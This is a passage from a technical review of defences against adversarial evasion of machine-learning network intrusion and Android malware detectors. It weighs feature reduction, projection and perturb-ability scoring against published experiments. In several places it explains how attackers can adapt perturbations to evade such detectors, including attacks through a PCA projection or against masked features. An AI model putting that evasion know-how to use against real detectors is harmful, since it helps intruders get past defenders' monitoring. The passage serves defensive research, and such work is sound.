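1. If an attacker may change every feature by up to $\epsilon$, the effects add up. For small changes, the loss rises by about $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradient components.
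2. Adding features makes each component smaller, but not fast enough to keep that sum constant.
3. A detector with fewer features therefore has a smaller sum, so the same $\epsilon$ does less damage.
4. The discarded features contributed little to detection, so the smaller detector still classifies unaltered flows correctly and by as wide a margin.

Together, these imply that the attacker needs a larger $\epsilon$ to evade the smaller detector.

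Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, supply the mathematics for the second premise. Before training, engineers usually give a network random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs to each neuron. This keeps the signal at a similar strength from layer to layer. With $d$ inputs, a typical gradient component then has a size proportional to $1/\sqrt{d}$, and the sum over all the inputs is proportional to

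$$d \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} = \sqrt{d}$$

Goodfellow and his co-authors had predicted that the sum would grow in proportion to $d$ itself, because they did not account for the weights shrinking as inputs are added. Under the corrected rule, cutting a flow detector from 123 inputs to 30 should roughly halve the sum.

The proof covers many common network designs, but only before training. To test whether the pattern holds after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained a network at each size. The networks had similar structures and the same number of parameters. After ordinary training, the sum of the gradient components still grew with $\sqrt{d}$, and PGD attacks succeeded more often at larger sizes. Accuracy on unattacked images did not depend on size.

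This is good evidence that extra inputs can make a network more vulnerable without making it more accurate. But the extra pixels were copies, so removing them could not lose any information. Some flow features are nearly as redundant, such as total bytes when the detector already has incoming and outgoing bytes, but others contain information that the rest don't.

The same paper suggests that reduction may not be the best remedy. Adversarial training weakened the effect of input size and, when strong enough, removed it, although accuracy fell somewhat. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues then tested photographs that really were 256 pixels wide and found that adversarial training on the full-size images gave a much better balance of accuracy and robustness than training on shrunken versions. Shrinking the images discarded useful detail, whereas adversarial training could teach the network to rely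 less on the vulnerable parts of the input.

### How the budget reverses the result

A linear example with invented numbers shows how much the argument depends on the budget. Consider two detectors, one with 100 features and one with 25. Each computes a weighted sum of its features, which all have the same weight, and flags a flow when the score is above zero. The squares of each detector's weights sum to 1, so with $d$ features each weight is $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.1 with 100 features and 0.2 with 25. The flow's original score is the same for both detectors.

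| What the attacker may do | Fall in score, 100 features | Fall in score, 25 features |
|---|---|---|
| Change every feature by $e$ | $10e$ | $5e$ |
| Change two features by 1 each | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Suppose the original score is 0.3. With $e = 0.04$, changing every feature lowers the larger detector's score by 0.4, so the flow evades it. The same change lowers the smaller detector's score by only 0.2, so it still flags the flow. If two features change by 1 each instead, the flow evades the smaller detector but not the larger one. Removing 75 features therefore makes the detector harder to evade with small changes to every feature, but easier to evade with large changes to a few.

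The theory of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues gives the same result if the budget stays fixed as the number of features, $d$, changes. When the budget limits the largest change to any feature, the possible rise in the loss grows as $\sqrt{d}$. When it limits the sum of all the changes, the possible rise shrinks as $1/\sqrt{d}$, so extra features help the defender. They conclude that vulnerability grows with dimension for every such measure of change because they let the total budget grow with the number of pixels. A growing budget makes sense for images, where the aim is to keep the change equally hard to see at any size, but a malware author who can safely add 20 entries to a program cannot add more just because the detector has more features.

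Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, reach a matching conclusion from how a classifier is trained. If the attacker is expected to make small changes to every feature, training should penalise the sum of the absolute weights, as Lasso does, which leaves many weights at zero. If the attacker is expected to change as few features as possible, training should penalise the largest weight, which spreads the weights evenly and forces the attacker to change more features.

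They tested several penalties on spam filters with 200 features and on detectors of malicious PDF files with 114. The attacker knew the classifier completely and tried to change as few features as possible. In the PDF test, the attacker could only increase the counts of certain keywords, because removing them might break the file. The classifier trained with a penalty on its largest weight held up best as the number of changed features grew. These were linear models trained on only 500 samples, but the data came from real security problems. The result also agrees with the two-feature attack in the example.

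For linear models, *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) finds that a limit on the largest change to any single feature favours models with many zero weights. When robustness is measured by straight-line distance instead, a model that uses all its features can be close to the best possible.

### The assumption of a fixed margin

The linear example assumes that the flow's original score stays the same when features are removed, which is a strong assumption. Suppose instead that every feature is equally informative and has a value of 0.1 for the malicious flow. The score is then 1.0 with 100 features and 0.5 with 25. Lowering every feature by 0.1 brings either score to zero, so reduction no longer helps against small changes to every feature. It also does more harm than before against large changes to a few features. An attacker must lower ten features by 1 each to bring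 the 100-feature detector's score to zero, but lowering three by 1 each pushes the 25-feature detector's score below zero.

Reduction is therefore more promising when it removes features that the attacker can exploit but that don't help separate the classes. Bao and colleagues illustrate this with a linear classifier trained on ten points from each of two classes, which differ in only one of two features. When trained on both features, the classifier fitted chance patterns in the useless one, which tilted its boundary away from the correct position. When trained on only the useful feature, its boundary was much closer to correct.

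The effect of a reduction also depends on which features remain. If the attacker can change only 20 of the 100 features in the example, by $e$ each, the score falls by $2e$. If all 20 remain after a reduction to 25 features, the score falls by $4e$, because each feature now has twice the weight. Such a reduction makes the detector weaker even against small changes.

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, measured how an attack's success depends on the share of inputs the attacker can change. They ran PGD on image classifiers but let it change only a random subset of the inputs. When they limited how much any one input could change, success depended almost entirely on that limit multiplied by the share. An attacker who controls a tenth of the inputs would thus need about ten times the limit to do as well as one who controls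 them all. On a large photograph classifier, success fell sharply only when the share dropped below about 10%. The subsets were random, so an attacker who could choose which inputs to control would probably do better.

### Absolute and relative effort

Bao and colleagues object to much of the earlier evidence against feature selection. They discuss two studies that found it made classifiers less secure because the attacker needed to change fewer features. One of these proposed choosing features for security as well as accuracy. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) describes this approach as maximising

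$$G + \lambda S$$

where $G$ estimates how well the classifier will do on new data, $S$ estimates how hard it is to evade, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Bao and colleagues explain that the study measured security as the average minimum number of changes needed to evade the classifier. They consider this comparison unfair to models with fewer features and propose measuring the change relative to the number of features instead. By this measure, they report, selection with Lasso makes linear classifiers more robust.

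Whether the smaller detector looks more robust can depend on how the attacker's effort is measured, even when the attack stays the same. In the fixed-margin example, an attacker who changes features by 1 each must change three of the larger detector's 100 features (3%) to remove a margin of 0.3, but only two of the smaller detector's 25 (8%). The smaller detector looks more robust by percentage, even though evading it takes fewer changes. The number of changes matters more to an attacker who has to edit a program or send traffic.

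However, relative change could matter for detecting altered samples. Bao and colleagues also report that these samples differ more, statistically, from genuine ones when the model has fewer features, so a separate detector for unusual inputs might catch them more easily. This would help only if the defender runs such a detector and it withstands an attacker who knows about it.

### Removing features from an Android malware detector

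Grosse and colleagues tested feature reduction in the same 2016 paper as distillation, starting from the same 545,333 features and using the same attack. The attack could add at most 20 manifest entries, which means large changes to a few features. The linear example predicts that feature reduction will backfire against this kind of attack.

The researchers first used three simple rules to choose features. For each reduced set, they trained new networks with two hidden layers of 200 neurons and repeated the attack.

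| Rule | Features left |
|---|---|
| Keep only manifest features | 233,727 |
| Drop the largest of the eight feature groups | 234,845 |
| Drop the two largest groups | 49,116 |
| Drop features found in very few applications (four cut-offs) | 177,438 to 44,942 |

The attack succeeded about 62% of the time against the full network. With two exceptions, it succeeded more often against the reduced networks, reaching 99% in the worst case. The clearer exception used the mildest frequency cut-off, which left 177,438 features and lowered the attack's success rate by around 8 percentage points. Grosse and colleagues did not see this improvement consistently across the networks and treated it as an exception.

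The 99% result came from the network that used only manifest features, which are the kind the attack could add. These features made up about 43% of the full detector's inputs and all of the reduced network's. The second rule, which drops the largest group, the network addresses, leaves 1,118 more features than keeping only the manifest. That matches the number of features in the three remaining groups taken from the program's code, which record the functions it calls and the permissions it uses. The attacker could not alter any of those features, and the network without them did worst. The 99% result is therefore evidence against this selection more than against using fewer features in general.

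A more careful test used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity tells us about another:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x} p(x) \sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)}$$

Here $X$ is a feature, $Y$ is the class, and $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of class $y$ among applications where the feature has the value $x$. The result is zero when the feature's value doesn't change the probability that an application is malicious. Grosse and colleagues ranked the features by this measure and trained networks on the top $n$, with $n$ from 50 to 2,000. Below 250 features, detection was too poor to be useful even without an attack. Between 250 and about 1,600 features, the attack succeeded at least 70% of the time and needed an average of 12.5 additions, compared with about 15 for the full network. Between about 1,500 and 1,900 features, some networks nearly matched the original,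 and at 1,700 the success rate was about 60%. Similar networks gave very different results, so the figure for any one value of $n$ is unreliable.

The comparison with the full network is also uncertain. Grosse and colleagues give its attack success rate as 62%, but they trained the reduced networks with 50% malware in each batch. In their own results, a full network trained this way has an attack success rate of 69.35%, with an average of 13.47 additions. Compared with that rate, 70% for a reduced network is hardly any change, and 60% is an improvement of about nine points. Keeping the most informative features may therefore do much less harm than the paper suggests.

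They also tried the reverse, training on the features with the lowest mutual information. They reasoned that a network with many equally weak features would not depend heavily on any one of them. Ordinary detection remained comparable with the full network's, but the attack succeeded 82% of the time on average, clearly more than either figure for the full network, and more than 90% of the time with very few features. Spreading the weight over many weak features should help against a few large changes if the margin stays the same, but weak features may also reduce the margin.

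Grosse and colleagues explain their results by arguing that when a classifier uses fewer features, each one has more effect on its output, so the attacker needs fewer additions. They did not rule out that a better selection method might help. Ibitoye and colleagues say in their survey that feature reduction proved inadequate, but they cite only Grosse and colleagues, so their conclusion adds no independent evidence.

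### Removing features from a network flow detector

elShehaby and Matrawy provide the most direct test on network traffic, in a draft released for comment. They tried about 2,200 configurations on the corrected CSE-CIC-IDS2018 data. The networks had one to five hidden layers and used 12, 30, 50, 75, 100 or all 123 inputs. The attacks were white-box FGSM, BIM and PGD, which can all make small changes to every feature.

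They ranked the features with an F-test, a filter method that compares how much a feature varies between classes with how much it varies within each class. The top 12 features accounted for about 95% of the total score. The table shows how the shallowest and deepest networks performed without an attack.

| Inputs | Detection rate, one hidden layer | Detection rate, five hidden layers | F1-score, one hidden layer | F1-score, five hidden layers |
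|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.9465 | 0.9582 | 0.9604 | 0.9780 |
| 30 | 0.9991 | 0.9998 | 0.9950 | 0.9998 |
| 123 | 0.9998 | 0.9998 | 0.9966 | 0.9980 |

Thirty inputs were enough for nearly perfect detection on this dataset. With 12, the networks missed 4% to 5% of unaltered malicious flows.

Networks with more inputs were generally easier to fool, as expected from the argument about input dimension. But at $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.3$, attacks succeeded more often with 12 inputs than with 30. elShehaby and Matrawy suggest that each of the 12 features carried so much weight that even a small change altered the classification. Another possible cause, given the lower detection rate, is that 12 features separate the classes less clearly. Many flows may then already lie close to the boundary, and the assumption of a fixed margin would fail.

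Deeper networks were also easier to fool on average. The activation function, the nonlinear function that each neuron applies to its input, mattered too. Networks using ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, did better than those using two smoother functions, tanh and ELU. The researchers combined these findings into what they call a "no-defense defense", a network with one hidden layer, about 30 features and ReLU.

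They compared this network with deeper ones that used all 123 inputs and had undergone adversarial training. At $\epsilon = 0.5$, the attack success rate stayed below 0.3 for the simple network. With ReLU, it exceeded 0.5 for the adversarially trained network with four hidden layers and 0.6 for the one with five. With tanh or ELU, it approached 1.0 for both depths.

### What the comparison can establish

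This comparison does not show that using fewer features works better than adversarial training. The simple network had fewer hidden layers as well as fewer inputs, and either could explain its advantage. To separate the two effects, the researchers would need to test a one-layer network with all 123 inputs and a deep network with only 30, each with and without adversarial training. The paper also doesn't state which attack or perturbation budget the adversarial training used. If the budget was small, poor results at $\epsilon = 0.5$ would not be surprising. The two defences can also be combined, so a defender would want to know how a shallow network with 30 features performs after adversarial training.

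Gradient masking is another concern, and elShehaby and Matrawy attribute ReLU's advantage to it. ReLU's derivative is zero for negative inputs, which can keep the gradient an attack relies on from reaching the features. If they are right, the success rate is low partly because the attacks missed alterations that would have worked. They could have tested this with a transfer or label-only attack, but tried neither. ReLU is not enough by itself to stop gradient attacks, since Grosse and colleagues used it in all their networks and still fooled them 35% to 84% of the time.

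Gradient masking is a weaker explanation for the effect of feature count, because networks with different numbers of inputs can use the same activation function. To explain the effect, masking would have to increase as features are removed. Testing whether it does would require attacks that don't need the detector's gradients.

Another result seems to conflict with the argument from dimension, but the conflict may come from how confidence was measured. elShehaby and Matrawy reported how much each attack reduced the model's confidence in the correct class, and found that the number of features made little difference. If using fewer features limits how much an attack can raise the loss, it should usually limit this drop too. However, the deepest networks changed their classifications most often while their reported confidence hardly fell. A confident network can't switch to the wrong class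 without losing much of its confidence in the correct one, so the paper may have measured confidence in whichever class the network chose. In that case, the result would be little evidence for or against the argument.

The altered inputs also may not correspond to possible traffic. Many of the 123 inputs are category columns, such as those for the protocol and the region of the destination address, and nothing in the reported procedure prevents an attack from giving them meaningless fractional values. Removing these columns would make the attack less successful without limiting a real intruder, which may account for some of the measured benefit of feature reduction. Repeating the tests with the category columns fixed and the derived features recomputed would show how much of the benefit remains.

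### Reconciling the flow and malware results

The two budgets predict the main results of both experiments. Removing features usually helped the attacker in Grosse and colleagues' experiment, which allowed a few large changes, but usually helped the defender in elShehaby and Matrawy's, which allowed small changes to every feature. The average number of additions fell after selection by mutual information, which also fits, since each addition should have a larger effect when fewer features share the weight.

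But this explanation is incomplete. The worst malware result came from removing every feature the attacker couldn't edit, which would be harmful under either budget. The best came from removing rare features, and the budgets alone give no reason to expect a reduction to help against a few large changes. On flows, the poor result with 12 inputs shows that reduction can also backfire against small changes everywhere. The experiments also differ in their inputs. After reduction, the malware networks still had hundreds to hundreds of thousands of yes-or-no inputs, while the flow networks had at most 123, most of them probably measurements and category columns.

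The obvious test is to run both kinds of attack on the same detectors. elShehaby and Matrawy could attack their networks with JSMA, limited to changing two or three features, and see whether those with 30 inputs became easier to fool than those with 123. If so, the budget would be a good explanation. If the smaller networks still did better, the cause would more likely be the data or how the researchers chose the features.

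Neither budget describes an intruder on a real network very well. A bot that waits longer and sends more bytes makes large changes to only two quantities, but those changes can alter many derived features. A detector that keeps 30 features computed from the same few quantities may therefore give the attacker almost as much influence as one that keeps all of them.

### Projection and its limits

PCA reduces the number of inputs without discarding whole features. Bao and colleagues describe a defence by Bhagoji and colleagues that drops the components along which the training data vary least. The idea is that attacks often exploit these components, where genuine samples differ little but the model may still be sensitive. Without them, the attacker has to use less effective components. A variant called anti-whitening keeps all the components but exaggerates the differences in their variance,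 which makes the less variable ones harder to exploit.

Projection can stop an alteration that was designed for an unprotected model, because any part of it that lies along the dropped directions disappears. An attacker who knows about the projection can avoid this loss. If $P$ is the matrix that converts a flow $x$ into its components $u$, and $\mu$ is the average of the training data, then

$$u = P(x - \mu), \qquad \nabla_x J = P^{\top}\,\nabla_u J$$

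The gradient with respect to the original features is the gradient with respect to the components multiplied by the transpose of $P$. An attacker can therefore run FGSM or PGD on the projection and the detector as one model, which directs the allowed perturbation towards changes that remain after the projection. An attacker without access to the parameters could train a substitute that includes its own projection, or use a label-only search.

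Using fewer components also doesn't necessarily reduce the attacker's influence, because the attacker still edits the original features. In the linear example, suppose PCA replaces the 100 features with a single component that weights each one by 0.1. Changing every feature by $e$ still moves the detector's input by $10e$, and changing two features by 1 each still moves it by 0.2, so the projection has not changed the effect of either attack. Projection helps only if it removes directions the detector was sensitive to and leaves the attacker with less effective ones.

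Bao and colleagues cite Bhagoji and colleagues' work among defences meant to detect adversarial inputs, and note that Carlini and Wagner defeated most of them with attacks designed for each one. This is a good reason not to accept results from attacks that ignore the PCA projection, though it doesn't measure how well PCA protects a flow detector. A fair test would compute gradients through the projection and compare the smallest successful alterations with and without it, measured in the original flow features.

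*Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) presents a related defence that exploits sparsity in a stage before the classifier. Sparsity means that a few large values can describe much natural data when the data is expressed in suitable terms. Theory and tests on handwritten digits support the method for linear classifiers when the attacker makes small changes to every pixel. The result doesn't cover attacks that make a few large changes, and network flows may not have the same kind of structure as images.

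### Gains from combined defences

Some proposals combine feature selection with other defences. Tafreshian and Zhang (2024), in *A Defensive Framework Against Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, used it alongside adversarial training, class balancing, new features, ensembles of models and tuning of the models' settings. They tested the framework on two public intrusion datasets, NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15. They generated the altered flows with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combined and modified the most successful ones while preserving some of the relationships between features.

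The defences were added in stages. The table gives the detection rates on altered flows for two ensembles, one of traditional models such as random forests and one of neural networks.

| Stage | NSL-KDD, traditional | NSL-KDD, neural | UNSW-NB15, traditional | UNSW-NB15, neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.050 | 0.157 | 0.064 | 0.150 |
| Adversarial training and balancing added | 0.644 | 0.722 | 0.512 | 0.689 |
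| Feature engineering and preprocessing added | 0.759 | 0.797 | 0.611 | 0.786 |
| Tuning added | 0.910 | 0.969 | 0.987 | 0.956 |

The stage that included feature selection raised the detection rate by 7.5 to 11.5 percentage points, a much smaller gain than adversarial training and balancing had produced earlier, and smaller than the gain from tuning afterwards. This gain can't be credited to using fewer features, because the same stage also rescaled the data and created new features, such as averages over time. The detector may even have ended up with more inputs. Detection of unaltered flows also improved at this stage, by 1.8 to 8.8 points, which suggests that part of the gain came from a better detector in general.

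Tafreshian and Zhang applied feature selection after adversarial training, and it might have helped more, less or not at all without that training. To measure what feature selection contributed, they would need to train the complete system with and without it, keep everything else the same, and generate new attacks against each version.

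## Removing the features an attacker can change

The malware detector that Grosse and colleagues weakened most had lost every feature the attacker could not change. The opposite choice is to remove the features that the attacker can change, and the argument for it is simple: an attacker gains nothing by altering a value that the detector doesn't read. Let $x_R$ be the part of a flow record that the detector uses. If nothing the attacker can do changes that part, then

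$$f(x'_R) = f(x_R)$$

for every detector $f$ and every altered flow $x'$. The altered flow gets the same verdict as the original, whatever the attack, the perturbation budget or the attacker's knowledge. The argument from input dimension claims only that a given budget does less damage to a smaller detector, whereas this one rules out any damage. It does not guarantee that the detector flagged the original flow.

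The argument has three premises: the defender can tell which features are manipulable, the remaining features don't depend on them, and the remaining features are enough to detect attacks. The invented bot connection shows how hard it is to satisfy all three. By waiting and padding, the attacker changed every feature except the protocol, the incoming bytes and the packet count. But the attacker also runs the server the bot contacts, and could easily make it send longer replies or more packets. Only the protocol would then remain, and the use of TCP isn't enough to identify a bot.

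### The cost of removing four features

Apruzzese and colleagues tested feature removal as an alternative to their distilled forest. They retrained the undistilled forest on the CTU-13 botnet captures without the four features that their attack alters directly: duration, outgoing bytes, incoming bytes and total packets. They then tested it on unaltered flows.

| Features used | F1-score | Precision | Detection rate |
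|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 0.9729 | 0.9774 | 0.9684 |
| Four removed | 0.8728 | 0.8497 | 0.8974 |

Out of 1,000 malicious flows, the reduced forest misses about 103, compared with 32 for the full one. The false alarms are a bigger problem. The precision figures mean that about 23 of every 1,000 alerts are false with all the features, and about 150 with four removed.

These figures would be worse on a network where attacks are rarer. If there are $r$ benign flows for each malicious one, $d$ is the detection rate and $q$ is the share of benign flows that the detector flags, then

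$$\text{precision} = \frac{d}{d + r\,q}$$

If the test sets had the same 20:1 ratio of benign to malicious flows as the training sets, the published figures imply that $q$ is about 0.11% for the full forest and 0.79% for the reduced one. Neither rate depends on how common attacks are, so as attacks become rarer, the number of correct alerts falls while the number of false alerts stays about the same.

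| Benign flows per malicious flow | False alerts per 1,000, all features | False alerts per 1,000, four removed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 23 | 150 |
| 100 | 104 | 469 |
| 619 | 417 | 846 |

The last row uses the ratio in one CTU-13 capture, which lasted just over four hours and contains about 1.12 million benign flows. At these rates, the full forest would raise about 1,250 false alarms during the capture, or one every 12 seconds, and the reduced forest about 8,900, or one every 1.7 seconds. These estimates are rough because the published figures are averages over six botnet families, but they show why Apruzzese and colleagues call the false alarms unacceptable.

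They did not test the reduced forest on altered flows. They assumed that removing features protects against changes to those features, and measured only how much performance the forest loses on unaltered flows. Their results therefore leave out the main potential advantage of removal. If the alterations have no effect on the reduced forest, it would still detect 0.8974 of the altered flows, compared with 0.5152 for the distilled forest and 0.2573 for the undistilled one. It would then have a higher overall detection rate than the undistilled forest if attackers altered more than about 10% of malicious flows, and than the distilled forest if they altered more than about 17%.

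The assumption may be false because five of the 20 features are calculated from the four removed ones. These five are total bytes, bytes per second, bytes per packet, packets per second and the ratio of outgoing to incoming bytes. The paper lists only the four as removed, so the other five probably stayed in.

If the remaining features included total bytes, bytes per second, bytes per packet and the ratio of outgoing to incoming bytes, the removed features could still be calculated from them. In the bot example, 2,000 total bytes at 500 bytes per second gives a duration of 4 seconds. At 200 bytes per packet, there were 10 packets, and a ratio of 1.5 splits the total into 1,200 outgoing and 800 incoming bytes. Every alteration in the experiment would therefore still change the detector's input. The drop in precision doesn't prove that information was lost, because a forest tests one feature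 at a time and would need many tests to reconstruct a duration from two other numbers.

If the researchers also removed the derived features, only 11 remained: the address types, ports, port types, direction, connection state, protocol, and two fields that mark a packet's priority. The forest would then have been safe from the alterations tested, and an F1-score of 0.87 would be quite good for so little information. The researchers could have found out which case applied by running the reduced forest on the existing altered flows.

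### Scoring features by simulating the attack

A defender can also run an attack to find which features are vulnerable. Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) do this in *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, and call their method adversarial feature reduction. They use their own evasion attack, which delays packets and inserts extra ones. The attack first generates target feature vectors that should look benign while staying close to the malicious originals. It then searches for changes to the traffic that bring its features near these targets.

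The defender runs this attack on the detector and measures how far each feature moved towards its target. For feature $j$,

$$r_j = 1 - \frac{|\hat{f}_j - f^*_j|}{|f_j - f^*_j|}$$

where $f_j$ is the original value, $\hat{f}_j$ is the value after the attack and $f^*_j$ is the target, with the ratio averaged over the targets. A value of 1 means that the feature reached its target, 0 means that it got no closer, and a negative value means that it ended up further away.

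Each feature's robustness score, $s_j$, starts at zero and changes with every malicious feature vector:

$$s_j \leftarrow \begin{cases} s_j - r_j & \text{if the attack made a detected vector undetected} \\ s_j + (1 - r_j) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The defender then divides the total by the number of vectors, which normally gives a score between −1 and 1, and deletes the features with the lowest scores.

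Suppose an attacker tries to lower a bot's bytes per second from 500 to a target of 300 and gets it down to 340. Then $r_j$ is 1 − 40/200 = 0.8. If the same thing happens for ten flows and nine evade detection, the feature's score is (−9 × 0.8 + 0.2)/10 = −0.7. A feature that never changes has an $r_j$ of 0, so its score is (9 × 0 + 1)/10 = 0.1. The defender would delete bytes per second first because its score is lower.

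The score's weakness is that it measures how far a feature moves but not how much the movement affects the verdict. A feature that moves all the way to its target gets a low score even if the detector hardly uses it. The defender could also keep a feature that moves only slightly, even though that small movement might be enough to change the verdict.

Han and colleagues tested the defence on one detector, Kitsune. Its features are running statistics on the size, number and timing of packets, which small neural networks are trained to reproduce. Kitsune raises an alarm when the reproduction is poor, a sign that the traffic is unusual. The researchers deleted 20% of the features and tested the reduced detector on six kinds of malicious traffic, including a botnet, a port scan, password guessing and floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a target.

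They report that the evasion rate fell by more than 50% in most cases, while the F1-score on ordinary traffic changed by no more than 5% in either direction. The loss in performance was much smaller than in the botnet experiment. But the attack had succeeded on 56% to 99% of the malicious packets that the undefended Kitsune caught, so halving those rates would still let 28% to 50% of those packets evade detection. The researchers also attacked detectors built on other models and on flow records, but did not report how well the defence protects them.

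As a control, Han and colleagues also reduced Kitsune's features with Lasso, again keeping 80%. This helped in some cases, but adversarial feature reduction was more effective overall. Since both methods deleted the same share of features, the difference must come from which features they deleted. That choice may be especially important for Kitsune because it divides the features into groups and gives each group its own small network. The 10% of features that the attack exploited most were spread across more than half of the groups.

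Adversarial training had only a limited and unstable effect in the same tests, but this comparison is less fair. Han and colleagues retrained the models on the generated target vectors, which real traffic doesn't have to match. They say the result was poor because such training can hinder the generation of targets but can't stop the attack from exploiting vulnerable features when it alters the traffic. Retraining on features computed from the altered traffic would have been a stronger test.

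### The perturb-ability score

A defender can also use knowledge of how networks work to decide which features an attacker can change, without running an attack. In *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2024) give each flow feature five scores between 0 and 1, with lower scores for features that are harder to change.

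| Criterion | Mark |
|---|---|
| Role in the connection | 0 for protocols, addresses, ports, services, connection states and directions; otherwise 1 |
| Number of possible values | 0.5 for two values, rising in a straight line to 1 at 255; 0 if the value never varies |
| Correlation with other features | $0.5 + 0.5/2^n$, where $n$ is the number of strongly correlated features |
| Attacker's access | 1 for features of the attacker's own packets; for features of replies or other connections, 1 if closely tied to one outgoing feature, 0.5 if tied to several, 0 if tied to none |
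| Dependence on the whole flow | 0.5 for means, standard deviations and similar features; otherwise 1 |

The perturb-ability score is the geometric mean of the five marks:

$$PS = \sqrt[5]{m_1 m_2 m_3 m_4 m_5}$$

A single mark of 0 makes the score 0, which puts the feature in the low class. A score of at least 0.87 is high, and anything in between is medium. The 0.87 threshold comes from the fifth root of 0.5, about 0.871, so a feature with one mark of 0.5 and four of 1 still counts as highly changeable.

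Duration, for example, isn't an identifier, has many possible values and depends on when the attacker sends packets. If it correlates strongly with three other features, its marks are 1, 1, 0.5625, 1 and 1, and its score is 0.89, which is high. Bytes per second with the same number of correlations might get 0.5 for depending on the whole flow. Its score would then be 0.78, which is medium, the class elShehaby and Matrawy give it. The destination port scores 0 because the first criterion covers ports.

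The bot changed its bytes per second just by waiting, as easily as it changed the duration, so the medium class offers little protection. The correlation criterion contributes to this problem. elShehaby and Matrawy count correlation as an obstacle because an attack that follows gradients may need to raise one feature and lower another when the two can only move together. An attacker who pads packets at random doesn't have this difficulty, and a feature that depends on a manipulable one gives that attacker another way to influence the detector. elShehaby and Matrawy acknowledge that some attacks ignore gradients, so they never let correlation reduce the mark below 0.5.

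The paper measures dependence between features with Pearson's correlation coefficient, which can miss relationships that aren't linear. For example, bytes per second is total bytes divided by duration, but its correlation with duration could be weak. A defender who knows how the flow program calculates each feature could list these dependencies directly and remove every feature calculated from one the attacker can change.

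In UNSW-NB15, 25 of the 47 features are in the low class, 4 in the medium and 18 in the high. In the corrected CSE-CIC-IDS2018, 38 of the 88 features are in the low class, 19 in the medium and 31 in the high. elShehaby and Matrawy checked these classes against eight papers on attacks that alter traffic. Vitorino and colleagues' attacks, for example, change the duration, the packet rate, the gaps between packets and the average packet length. Most of the features these attacks could affect across the eight papers were in the high class, and a smaller number were in the medium class. elShehaby and Matrawy identified the affected features from their own knowledge of networks, so the check is not fully independent of the scores.

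### Selection and masking

The simplest way to use the scores is to train a detector on the low-scoring features alone. Masking instead keeps every input but replaces each changeable feature with a constant, such as its average in the training data. Masking features during both training and use gives the detector the same information as removing them, without changing the model's architecture. Masking only during use avoids retraining, but the detector loses features it learned to rely on.

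elShehaby and Matrawy tried these methods on the two flow datasets and on MCFP, a collection of malware traffic captures from the Stratosphere Laboratory. The table gives F1-scores for some of their models when only the low-scoring features remain. The support vector machine is a linear classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest samples of each class.

| Dataset and model | All features | Low class only | Masked only during use |
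|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15, neural network | 0.9557 | 0.9544 | 0.9483 |
| UNSW-NB15, random forest | 0.9607 | 0.9585 | 0.9408 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018, neural network | 0.9997 | 0.9998 | 0.9839 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018, random forest | 0.9999 | 0.9998 | 0.9749 |
| MCFP, neural network | 0.9995 | 0.9990 | 0.9798 |
| MCFP, random forest | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.9547 |
| MCFP, support vector machine | 0.9852 | 0.9891 | 0.4416 |

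Feature selection barely reduced performance here, whereas the botnet forest lost ten points of F1-score. One likely reason is that the flow datasets have more features, so more useful ones remain after selection. In UNSW-NB15, for example, some features count how many of the last 100 connections went to the same address or used the same service.

A less welcome explanation is that some low-scoring features reveal how the datasets' creators staged the attacks. elShehaby and Matrawy converted destination addresses into regions and destination ports into applications, and used both as inputs. If the staged attacks all target a few machines and services, a detector can learn to recognise those targets instead of malicious behaviour. Their paper discusses this risk for raw addresses and argues that regions reduce it. In the MCFP experiments, they excluded addresses and the detection scores stayed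 high, so addresses can't be the whole explanation. But ports are also in the low class and could reveal the same kind of information. Training on one network and testing on another would better show whether detectors rely on these clues.

Masking only during use was less reliable. The support vector machine's detection rate on MCFP fell to 0.306, so it missed 69% of the malicious flows even when no attacker had altered them. elShehaby and Matrawy later raised the model's F1-score on malicious traffic from 0.44 to 0.82, partly by adjusting its decision threshold and the weight given to each class.

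### Zero success for the attacker

The researchers then attacked the MCFP detectors with a method by Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi that adds a few random bytes to packets and needs no knowledge of the detector. When the detectors used all the features, the attack succeeded against the support vector machine on 22.5% of TCP samples and 39.4% of UDP samples, and against a convolutional neural network on 38.4% of UDP samples. After selection or either form of masking, the success rate was 0% for every model.

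In five of the eight combinations of model and protocol, however, the attack success rate was already 0% with all the features. The improvement in the other three is expected, because padding changes byte counts and packet lengths, which the detector no longer uses. The experiment confirms that the scoring identified the features that mattered to this attack, but another attack could change different ones. The support vector machine with masking only during use also had an attack success rate of 0%, because that measure excludes the 69% of malicious flows that the model missed before the attack.

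elShehaby and Matrawy also used two attacks that edit flow records within limits meant to keep them realistic. On UNSW-NB15, one attack estimated gradients by querying a detector made of decision trees and fooled it on 19.79% of 4,533 samples. The other, a version of Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack, fooled a neural network on 59.70%. Masking during use reduced both rates to 0%, even when the medium features stayed visible.

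The paper does not describe rebuilding either attack against the masked detector. An attacker who knew about the mask could search only for changes to the remaining features. This matters most when the detector still uses the medium features, because an attacker can change several of them.

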